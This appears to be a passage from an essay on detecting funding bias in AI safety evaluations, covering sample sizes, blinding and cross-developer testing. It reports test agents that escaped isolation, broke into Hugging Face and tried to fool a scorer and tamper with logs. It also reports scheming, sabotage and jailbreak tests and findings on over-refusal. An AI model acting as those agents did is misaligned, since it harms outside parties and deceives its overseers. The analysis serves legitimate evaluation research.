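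In-kind support needs its own entry because researchers can also depend on a company for access to its models. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) argues that universities are vulnerable because they increasingly rely on companies' data and computing power. Hong's participants used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which presumably required the developers' help. But every study of a commercial model needs access to it, so a yes-or-no entry for access would mark almost all of them. Coders should distinguish ordinary paid access from free or special access that a company could withdraw.

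The four papers are also not independent of one another. Three SecureBio researchers who co-wrote Zhang's paper helped with Hong's trial, and one of them sat on its adjudication committee. An Amazon researcher who co-wrote Gupta's paper also helped with Hong's trial.

This overlap makes it less likely that funding explains why Hong and Zhang disagree. Both teams also used models from mid-2025, including several of the same ones. The obvious difference is the task. A model could answer written questions about viruses very well and still not teach a novice to keep cells alive in a dish, so both papers could be right. A table that listed only each paper's funder and the direction of its result would leave out this difference in task.

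The difficulty of the task can also affect whether a trial finds uplift. Romero-Severson's team note that a trial can't detect uplift if most people succeed with the internet alone, and Hong's trial shows that uplift is also hard to detect if almost everyone fails. A funder that wanted a reassuring result could choose a task at either extreme, much as a drug company can choose a weak comparator. Hong's team don't seem to have made their task too hard on purpose. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Coders should still record how many people in the comparison group succeeded.

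The choice of comparison can completely change how a paper is coded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Beam's developer, Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus using only Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using only the internet. At most, it could show that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi K3, which matters for deciding whether to release Beam but doesn't establish whether either model gives novices material uplift.

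The result in Gupta's paper would count in the opposite direction if the question were about radiological weapons instead of biology. The paper is evidence that a developer will sometimes publish an alarming result about its own model. But the alarming result came with a reassuring one, since Amazon changed the model before release and reports that it then passed the same test.

### A trial run with eleven studies

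Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies of uplift from 2023 to 2026, including the four above, and summarize each finding in one line. In six, a developer (OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon) tested its own model. The table sorts the summaries by the direction of the finding.

| | Reassuring | Alarming or unclear | Share reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing its own model | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Other studies | 2 | 3 | 40% |

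Developers' studies were about twice as likely to be reassuring as the others. But if studies in both groups were equally likely to be reassuring, chance would produce a split at least this unusual about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The count also breaks most of the rules above. The summaries come from a team that includes Amazon staff, the coding was not blinded, and the six developer studies come from only three companies. The "other" group includes Hong's trial, which received money from developers.

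Timing is another problem because the models keep improving. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the evidence then available did not support popular concerns. Even if that was right about the models of 2024, it could be wrong about those of 2026. The one alarming developer study on the list tested Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, and estimated uplift of 2.53 times. A proper study would compare only papers that tested models released around the same time.

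Most of the developer studies on this list are model reports and web posts, so coders who include only journal articles will lose them. Even with those studies included, the sample may still be missing tests that developers decided not to publish.

### How many papers it would take

Suppose that 60% of one group's papers are alarming and 40% of the other's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

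[1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97 papers

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance, and 0.5 is the average of the two shares.

Detecting a larger gap would take far fewer papers. Among the meat studies that Teimouri's team coded, 69% of those with industry ties were favorable, compared with 9% of those without. If AI safety papers differed as much, about ten per group would be enough. A small study could therefore detect an extreme bias but would probably miss a moderate one.

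The formula assumes that every paper is independent. Papers from one organization share staff, methods and managers, so they tend to agree. Statisticians measure this with a within-organization correlation, which is 0 if two papers from the same organization are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always agree. With ten papers per organization and a correlation of 0.3, the required number grows by a factor of

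1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

and 97 × 3.7 is about 359 papers per group, or 36 organizations on each side.

Collecting more papers from the same organizations would not solve this. If papers from the same organization have a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than about 3.3 independent papers (1 ÷ 0.3). Each side would still need at least 30 organizations, and far fewer than 30 developers publish research on this question. The 0.3 is an assumption, but even at 0.1 the requirement falls only to about 184 papers from 19 organizations per side, which is still too many.

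A researcher comparing only a few funders can treat each funder as a single observation. The researcher calculates the share of each funder's papers that are alarming, averages the shares for developers and for donors, and checks how unusual the difference between the averages is among all the ways of dividing the funders into two groups of the same sizes. With three developers and three donors, there are only 20 ways to choose which three funders count as developers. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if every donor's share is higher than every developer's, however many papers each funder has paid for.

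That p-value is also one-sided, which is appropriate only if the researcher predicted the direction beforehand. A two-sided test is safer because a developer could gain from either kind of finding, but the smallest two-sided p-value possible here is 0.10. With four funders on each side, there are 70 possible divisions and the smallest two-sided p-value is about 0.03, so four per side is the practical minimum.

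Another way to get more papers is to include reviews, commentaries and tests of models without human participants, as Hendlin's team did when they coded 826 articles on tobacco harm reduction. This would make the sample large enough to detect a moderate gap, at least if the papers came from many organizations. But opinion pieces are harder to rate than trials, and a broader sample makes it more likely that different funders' papers address different questions.

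### Hiding the source from raters

Experts in this field judge research partly by where it comes from. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several questioned the rigor and neutrality of industry research. One also thought AI safety researchers were probably prejudiced against work from traditional academia. Raters with either view might read the same hedged conclusion differently if they knew who wrote it.

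Heres's team hid the sponsor by replacing two drug names. An AI paper contains many more clues to its sponsor. If it tests an unreleased model, it almost certainly comes from the developer or an evaluator working with the developer. It may refer to a company's own safety policy, use a benchmark that one organization is known for, or recruit participants from the authors' workplace. Regular readers will also recognize a developer's house style.

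Software can remove the acknowledgments and affiliations and replace the names of models, companies and benchmarks with neutral labels, but it can't easily remove style. Zhang's team used AI annotators to analyze the novices' written answers without telling them which novices had used a model. But the answers written with a model were about 38 words longer and 22 percentage points more likely to include step-by-step lists, so an annotator could have told the groups apart. Gupta's team went further and removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the attack plans before experts graded them, but this would also have left the style intact.

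A language model could rewrite every conclusion in the same plain style, but it might also change the meaning, for example by shortening "did not substantially increase" to "did not increase". Someone who isn't rating the papers should compare each rewritten conclusion with the original. If a language model also rates the papers, it may recognize a well-known paper from its training data even without the names. Researchers can check for this by asking it who wrote each masked text.

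They can test the human raters in a similar way, by asking them to guess the funder. With 100 papers split evenly between two kinds of funder, a rater would get 60 or more right by luck only about 3% of the time. But raters could score that high even if the masking worked. A rater who expects developers to publish reassuring papers will guess "developer" whenever the conclusion is reassuring, and if developer-funded papers do tend to be more reassuring, many of those guesses will be right. It would be better to have people other than the raters guess, using text with the results and conclusions removed.

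### Finding ties with software

Recording the funders and other ties of several hundred papers by hand is slow. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) tests InfluenceMapper, which does part of this work. The paper applies the tool to 2,046 studies that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had reviewed to judge whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer.

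A program first extracts the authors' names, their affiliations and the statements at the end of the paper. A version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini, trained on 7,861 annotated biomedical papers, then lists every organization mentioned and sorts its relationship to the study or to an author into one of 40 types. DeBono's team used keywords, web searches and their own judgment to decide which organizations belonged to industry, because language models could not reliably tell a group like the Benzene Health Research Consortium from a university or government body.

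Two of the researchers then checked every industry tie that the tool had reported.

| Tie reported by the tool | Correct for benzene | Correct for cobalt | Correct for aspartame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry funded the study | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Author received a research grant from industry | 83% | 59% | 54% |

The tool was very reliable when it identified a company as a study's funder, but much less reliable when it attributed a grant to a particular author.

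These percentages are the share of reported ties that were real. They don't account for real ties the tool missed, so a tool that found 50 of 100 real ties and reported nothing else would score 100%. DeBono and colleagues did not test for missed ties, but there were probably many, because the program lost 45% to 63% of authors' affiliations, depending on the chemical. Of the organizations it found, 1,492 had an uncertain connection to industry or could not be identified.

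When the software misses a tie, it puts a funded paper in the wrong group, which makes funding bias look smaller. Suppose 40 of 100 developer-funded papers and 60 of 100 other papers are alarming, and the software misses the ties of half the developer-funded papers. The other group then has 150 papers, of which 80 (53%) are alarming. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, and detecting it would take about 219 papers per group instead of 97.

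The problem would probably be worse for AI safety papers. Zhang's paper has no funding statement for the software to read. Hong's has one, but the help from developers' staff appears only in a long list of thanks. The policy article that Casper and colleagues criticized left out company ties, so software that reads only the paper could not have found them. Papers also seldom mention researchers' former jobs, which can matter if a researcher still owns shares in the company.

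Software could still produce a useful first list of ties if it combined affiliations with acknowledgments, as the dataset built by Gnewuch and Ruas does. Researchers would then need to check résumés and company pages, and to search by hand a random sample of the papers in which the software found no ties, to estimate how many it had missed. InfluenceMapper also relies on a model from OpenAI, one of the funders whose ties a study of AI papers would record. Running the extraction again with another company's model would be an easy precaution.

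### What a positive or null result would mean

Suppose developer-funded papers are reassuring more often than donor-funded ones, even among studies with the same kind of task and models of the same age. This would show that funding is associated with conclusions, but not which group was biased. Developers might have steered their researchers toward reassurance, or donors might have steered theirs toward alarm. Each might also have hired people who already agreed with it, as in industrial selection. Barnes and Bero's readers could tell which side was wrong because other evidence had shown that passive smoking is harmful, but there is no agreed answer about uplift.

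If papers funded by neither developers nor donors mostly agreed with one of those two groups' papers, the other group's papers would look more suspect, though universities and governments can have preferences too. If the gap were larger when a funder could influence the design or block publication than when it only gave money, picking like-minded researchers would be a less convincing explanation for the gap. Coders should therefore record what each funder was allowed to do, a detail that Hong's team disclosed.

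A null result would be easy to misread. If each group had 20 independent papers and half of each were alarming, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −31 to +31 percentage points, so the study could not rule out the 20-point gap it set out to find. Hong's trial had the same problem because so few people completed the tasks. The team calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

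A null result could also come from combining funders that want opposite answers, from funding ties missing from the data, or from the same experts advising both sides, as happened with Hong's and Zhang's papers. It would suggest that funding makes little difference only if the confidence interval were narrow. If half the papers in each group were alarming, a study would need about 192 independent papers per group to rule out a gap of more than 10 percentage points in either direction.

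## Testing the same AI system under different payers

Hong's and Zhang's papers reached opposite conclusions about novices and biology, but they set different tasks, so funding may have played no part in the disagreement. A better comparison would have different payers run the same test on the same model, as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. AI models suit this approach better than drugs because every copy of a model version is identical, while each drug trial enrolls different patients.

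Each comparison would cover one version of a model and one test, with results from the model's developer, a rival developer and an outside body. The outside body would fill the role of the public funders in CATIE and ALLHAT at far lower cost. One run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a reasoning test cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, while CATIE reportedly cost over $40 million.

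### A crossover between sponsors

In a crossover trial, each patient takes both drugs in turn, so differences between patients cancel out. Two AI developers can do something similar if each tests its own model and its rival's. The table gives invented figures for the share of harmful requests that each model refuses.

| Tester | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model | Lead of Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
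| Anthropic | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| OpenAI | 84% | 86% | −2 points |

The lead of Anthropic's model changes by 12 points depending on which company does the testing. If the model were better, it would lead in both rows, and if one company graded more strictly, both of the scores it gave would be lower. Neither would explain the 12-point change, which is the two companies' combined bias toward their own models, or 6 points each if they are equally biased.

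As with Lilly's and Janssen's trials, the calculation doesn't require anyone to know in advance which product is better. But it can't show how much each company contributed to the 12 points, and it works only if both companies run the same test in the same way.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

The closest real example is from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for alignment, that is, whether they behave as their makers intend. Both published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) reported its own. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

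In Anthropic's main test, an AI auditor built from Claude played the user in more than a thousand long conversations. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had taken part. OpenAI tested whether models follow their instructions, resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), invent facts and scheme. In the scheming test, OpenAI put each model through 13 difficult situations, 100 times each, to see whether the model would misbehave and then lie about it.

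The two companies ran different tests, but three subjects overlap.

| Subject | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | o3 and Sonnet 4 were cautious; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above both Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker |
| Refusing too often | o3 refused inappropriately most often | Claude models refused up to 70% of factual questions |
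| Deception and sabotage | Claude models succeeded more often at hidden sabotage | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; almost no difference between the companies |

Neither company consistently favored its own models. Bowman and colleagues concluded that o3 was at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models. OpenAI found Claude best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. It also checked the jailbreak results by hand and attributed most of Claude's lower score to errors by its automatic grader. By contrast, in the antipsychotic trials, 18 of 21 reports by rival sponsors favored the sponsor's own drug.

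The results on refusals look more like the antipsychotic trials, because each company found that its rival's models refused too much. But the companies tested different things, so both could be right. Anthropic counted refusals of low-risk requests, such as routine cybersecurity work, and OpenAI's o3 scored high on this measure in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and Claude's refusals also meant that it invented fewer answers.

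The way developers build tests could also have hidden a bias toward their own models. OpenAI's testers found many of their prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, then ran the same prompts on Claude. Anthropic designed some of its scenarios around Claude's known problems. A test built to find one model's faults tends to make other models look better, which could have canceled out any funding bias in favor of the developer's own model.

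Each company also had reasons to soften its criticism. They showed each other their results before publication, and a company that criticized its rival harshly could expect harsh criticism back. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, so criticism of the older models did them less harm. Both companies also benefit from showing that AI models are safe enough to sell, and Bowman's team concluded that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". That conclusion may well be correct, but a comparison between rivals can't detect a bias they share.

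Raters would also need some judgment to code the reports. The summary of Anthropic's report describes both o3 and o4-mini as aligned at least as well as Claude, but a later section groups o4-mini with the models that did worse on many measures. A rater who read only the summary would record a better result for OpenAI than one who read the whole report.

### When the setup differs

Anthropic's main test ran Claude with its reasoning turned off, while OpenAI usually turned it on. Anthropic also gave every model tools through software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. These errors could make a rival's model look incompetent, or look safe because it failed to carry out a harmful plan. The hidden-sabotage test used the tool support built into each company's own service, but it did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn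 to the next. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference in sabotage to how capable the models were under that limitation.

A larger example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts AI agents into unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and controls what it remembers between steps. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. Buntz (2026) reported on September 3, in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

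One organization produced both of Astra's scores, 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and 62.7% with the Standard harness. If OpenAI had published the first and ARC Prize the second, a reader might have blamed funding for the 37-point gap. The harness also affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. TNW adds that many outlets, including TNW itself, had compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness, a comparison in which both the model and the harness differed.

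OpenAI had already disputed GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes rerunning the test with software that retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. Anyone who simply compared OpenAI's result with the outside one would have found a threefold difference in OpenAI's favor.

Either harness is a reasonable choice, because a common one tests every company's model on the same terms, while a provider's own may better show what its model can do. But the choice can also introduce bias, much as drug companies' choice of dose for a competitor's drug could. The solution is for each tester to use both harnesses. The difference between one tester's two results is then the effect of the harness. When two testers with different payers use the same harness, the difference between their results is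 the effect of the payer.

Several other conditions can change a result.

| What has to match | What happened when it changed |
|---|---|
| Memory between steps | Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% |
| Surrounding software and standing instructions | Attempts to compromise computer infrastructure fell by up to 100 times or more in one OpenAI test |
| Reasoning on or off | Claude Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on |
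| Web access | Factual questions that models often got wrong became almost trivial |
| Grading | Errors by the grader produced most of Claude's deficit on one jailbreak test |

The second row, from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a security incident, matters when comparing system cards with outside reports. A system card is a developer's own report on a new model's abilities and risks. It may describe the product with its safeguards on, while an outside evaluator such as METR or Britain's AI Security Institute may have tested an earlier version with the safeguards off. The developer would then report a much safer model even if both reports were accurate. Two such reports can be compared only if they give results for the same test, model version and safeguards.

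Matching the setups can also put one company's models at a disadvantage. In a test that asked models to act as math tutors without giving away the answers, OpenAI's models did better when they received their instructions through a "developer message". Claude had no such feature, so OpenAI based its main comparison on results without developer messages. That was fair to Claude, but it understated how well OpenAI's models would behave in a well-built product.

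### Two accounts of one incident

Different payers can also investigate the same event. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to use a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they exchanged messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

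OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. The same day, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published a joint investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents wanted from Hugging Face | Solutions to their tasks | Mainly information about how the automatic scorer worked |
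| Conditions that contributed | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents | Impossible tasks, long running times and contact with other agents |
| Severity | A critical shift in computer security, but no effect on OpenAI's customer data | Extent of the break-in not assessed |

The two reports largely agree on the conditions but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI's version is somewhat more reassuring, because looking up answers is a familiar kind of cheating, while studying a scorer to fool it suggests a more elaborate deception. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists finding task solutions among the agents' less common reasons.

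But this difference is hard to attribute to funding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, gives an account much closer to METR's. It explains that many agents already had the hidden code and kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The technical report also describes attempts to fool the scorer and tamper with logs. The accounts seem to differ mostly in emphasis, and OpenAI's own two documents also differ from each other in this way.

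OpenAI's most reassuring explanation for the incident is a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The same report shows that some of the underlying behavior, such as probing computer systems for ways around a task, became more common while OpenAI was training the main model involved. METR's investigators could not determine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

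OpenAI sounded about as alarmed as the outsiders did. In its blog post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. OpenAI's report also includes findings that embarrass the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

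This candor is weak evidence that a developer's reports are unbiased in general. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI would have found it hard to play down. The blog post also warns that other companies' models will soon have similar abilities, which makes the problem look industry-wide rather than specific to OpenAI. A developer has much more freedom in how it reports a test that nobody outside the company knows about.

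The two reports also aren't independent. METR relied on data from OpenAI, and OpenAI used METR's findings in its own report. There were so many transcripts that METR's team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of them, though it is an OpenAI model and had taken part in the attack. The team noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

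### How many pairs it would take

Suppose a researcher finds ten pairs of reports, each with a developer and an outside body running the same test on the same model with the same setup. In nine of them the developer reports the result that the researcher had recorded in advance as the one it would prefer. The researcher can use a sign test, as Heres's team did with antipsychotic abstracts. Ten fair coin tosses can turn out in 1,024 ways. Ten of these give exactly nine heads and one gives ten, so the two-sided p-value is

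2 × (10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.02

If developers got their preferred result in eight of ten pairs, the p-value would be 0.11, and one more such pair would make the result significant. The test would also often miss real bias. If developers got their preferred result in 80% of all pairs, a sample of ten would include nine or more such pairs only about 38% of the time. A sign test ignores tied pairs, so any ties would reduce the sample further.

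The p-value of 0.02 also assumes that the ten pairs are independent, but pairs from one company are no more independent than papers from one organization. If OpenAI always retained its models' reasoning between steps and outside testers never did, that difference could shift the results of all ten pairs in the same direction, and together they would provide little more evidence than one pair. Using the same outside evaluator for every pair creates a similar problem.

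Suppose two companies each supply five of the ten pairs, and pairs from the same company have a correlation of 0.3. The formula used earlier for papers from the same organization gives 10 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3), so the ten pairs contain about as much information as 4.5 independent ones. Even five independent pairs that all pointed the same way would only bring the p-value down to 0.06.

A stricter method counts each company once, by the direction in which most of its pairs lean. With three companies, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes six companies, all leaning the same way (2 ÷ 64 ≈ 0.03). The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic involved only two companies, so it could not have shown how developers in general behave, however many tests they had run.

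The size of the differences is therefore more useful than the count. If a developer and an outsider each run the same test 1,000 times and get 4% and 12%, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, even in a single pair. The gap would show that something differed between these two testers on this model. The researcher could then look for the cause in the prompts, the grading and the logs, which is much easier than finding out why two drug trials disagreed.

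### Who could pay, and who controls access

A disinterested payer for these tests is hard to find because developers, donors and governments all have their own interests. Tests funded by a rival developer are useful for checking claims about which model is better, but not for checking whether the whole industry is too optimistic.

A common fund could help if developers, donors and governments all paid into it and none of them could choose the evaluator or block a result. Their interests would partly offset each other, though whoever ran the fund would still have to choose which tests to pay for.

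In CATIE, each drug company advised on the dose of its own product but did not run the trial. Similarly, each AI developer could specify the best setup for its own model, and an outside body could run that setup alongside a standard one and publish both results. ARC Prize's two scores for Astra come close to this. After the 2025 exercise, OpenAI noted that standard testing software would make such work easier, and named the British and American governments' AI testing bodies as places where independent evaluators could help.

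Access is the harder problem. Anyone with enough money can test a released model through its developer's paid service, but usually with the safeguards on. OpenAI and Anthropic each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test its models. Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model or to its internal records.

METR's investigation shows how much control this gives a developer, even a cooperative one. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI agreed the questions with the investigators in advance, set the range of dates and could remove any non-public information except the basic terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators acknowledged that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in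 future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and provided a second, overlapping set of 1,196, picked by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. This added access led the investigators to substantially revise and expand their report. If the visit had ended after the two days first planned, they would have published a less complete account, even if no one had hidden anything.

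They also could not run the main model themselves, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the test. For reliable comparisons, developers would need to store old versions securely and let approved evaluators use them.

Embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer permanently, could see more than visiting evaluators do. They could test the same version as the company's staff, before release and with the same software, which would remove most of the differences in setup. They could also keep a list of every safety test the company ran, including unpublished ones, which would serve the same purpose as trial registration does for drugs. But they may come to share the views of the staff they work beside, and if the company hosts them voluntarily, it can end the arrangement.

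Audits required by law would reduce that last risk, since a developer could not refuse the next visit after a critical report. Their value would depend, among other things, on whether the auditor could choose the questions, see unpublished tests and publish without the developer's consent. If each developer chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor would have the same interest in winning the next contract as any other paid evaluator.
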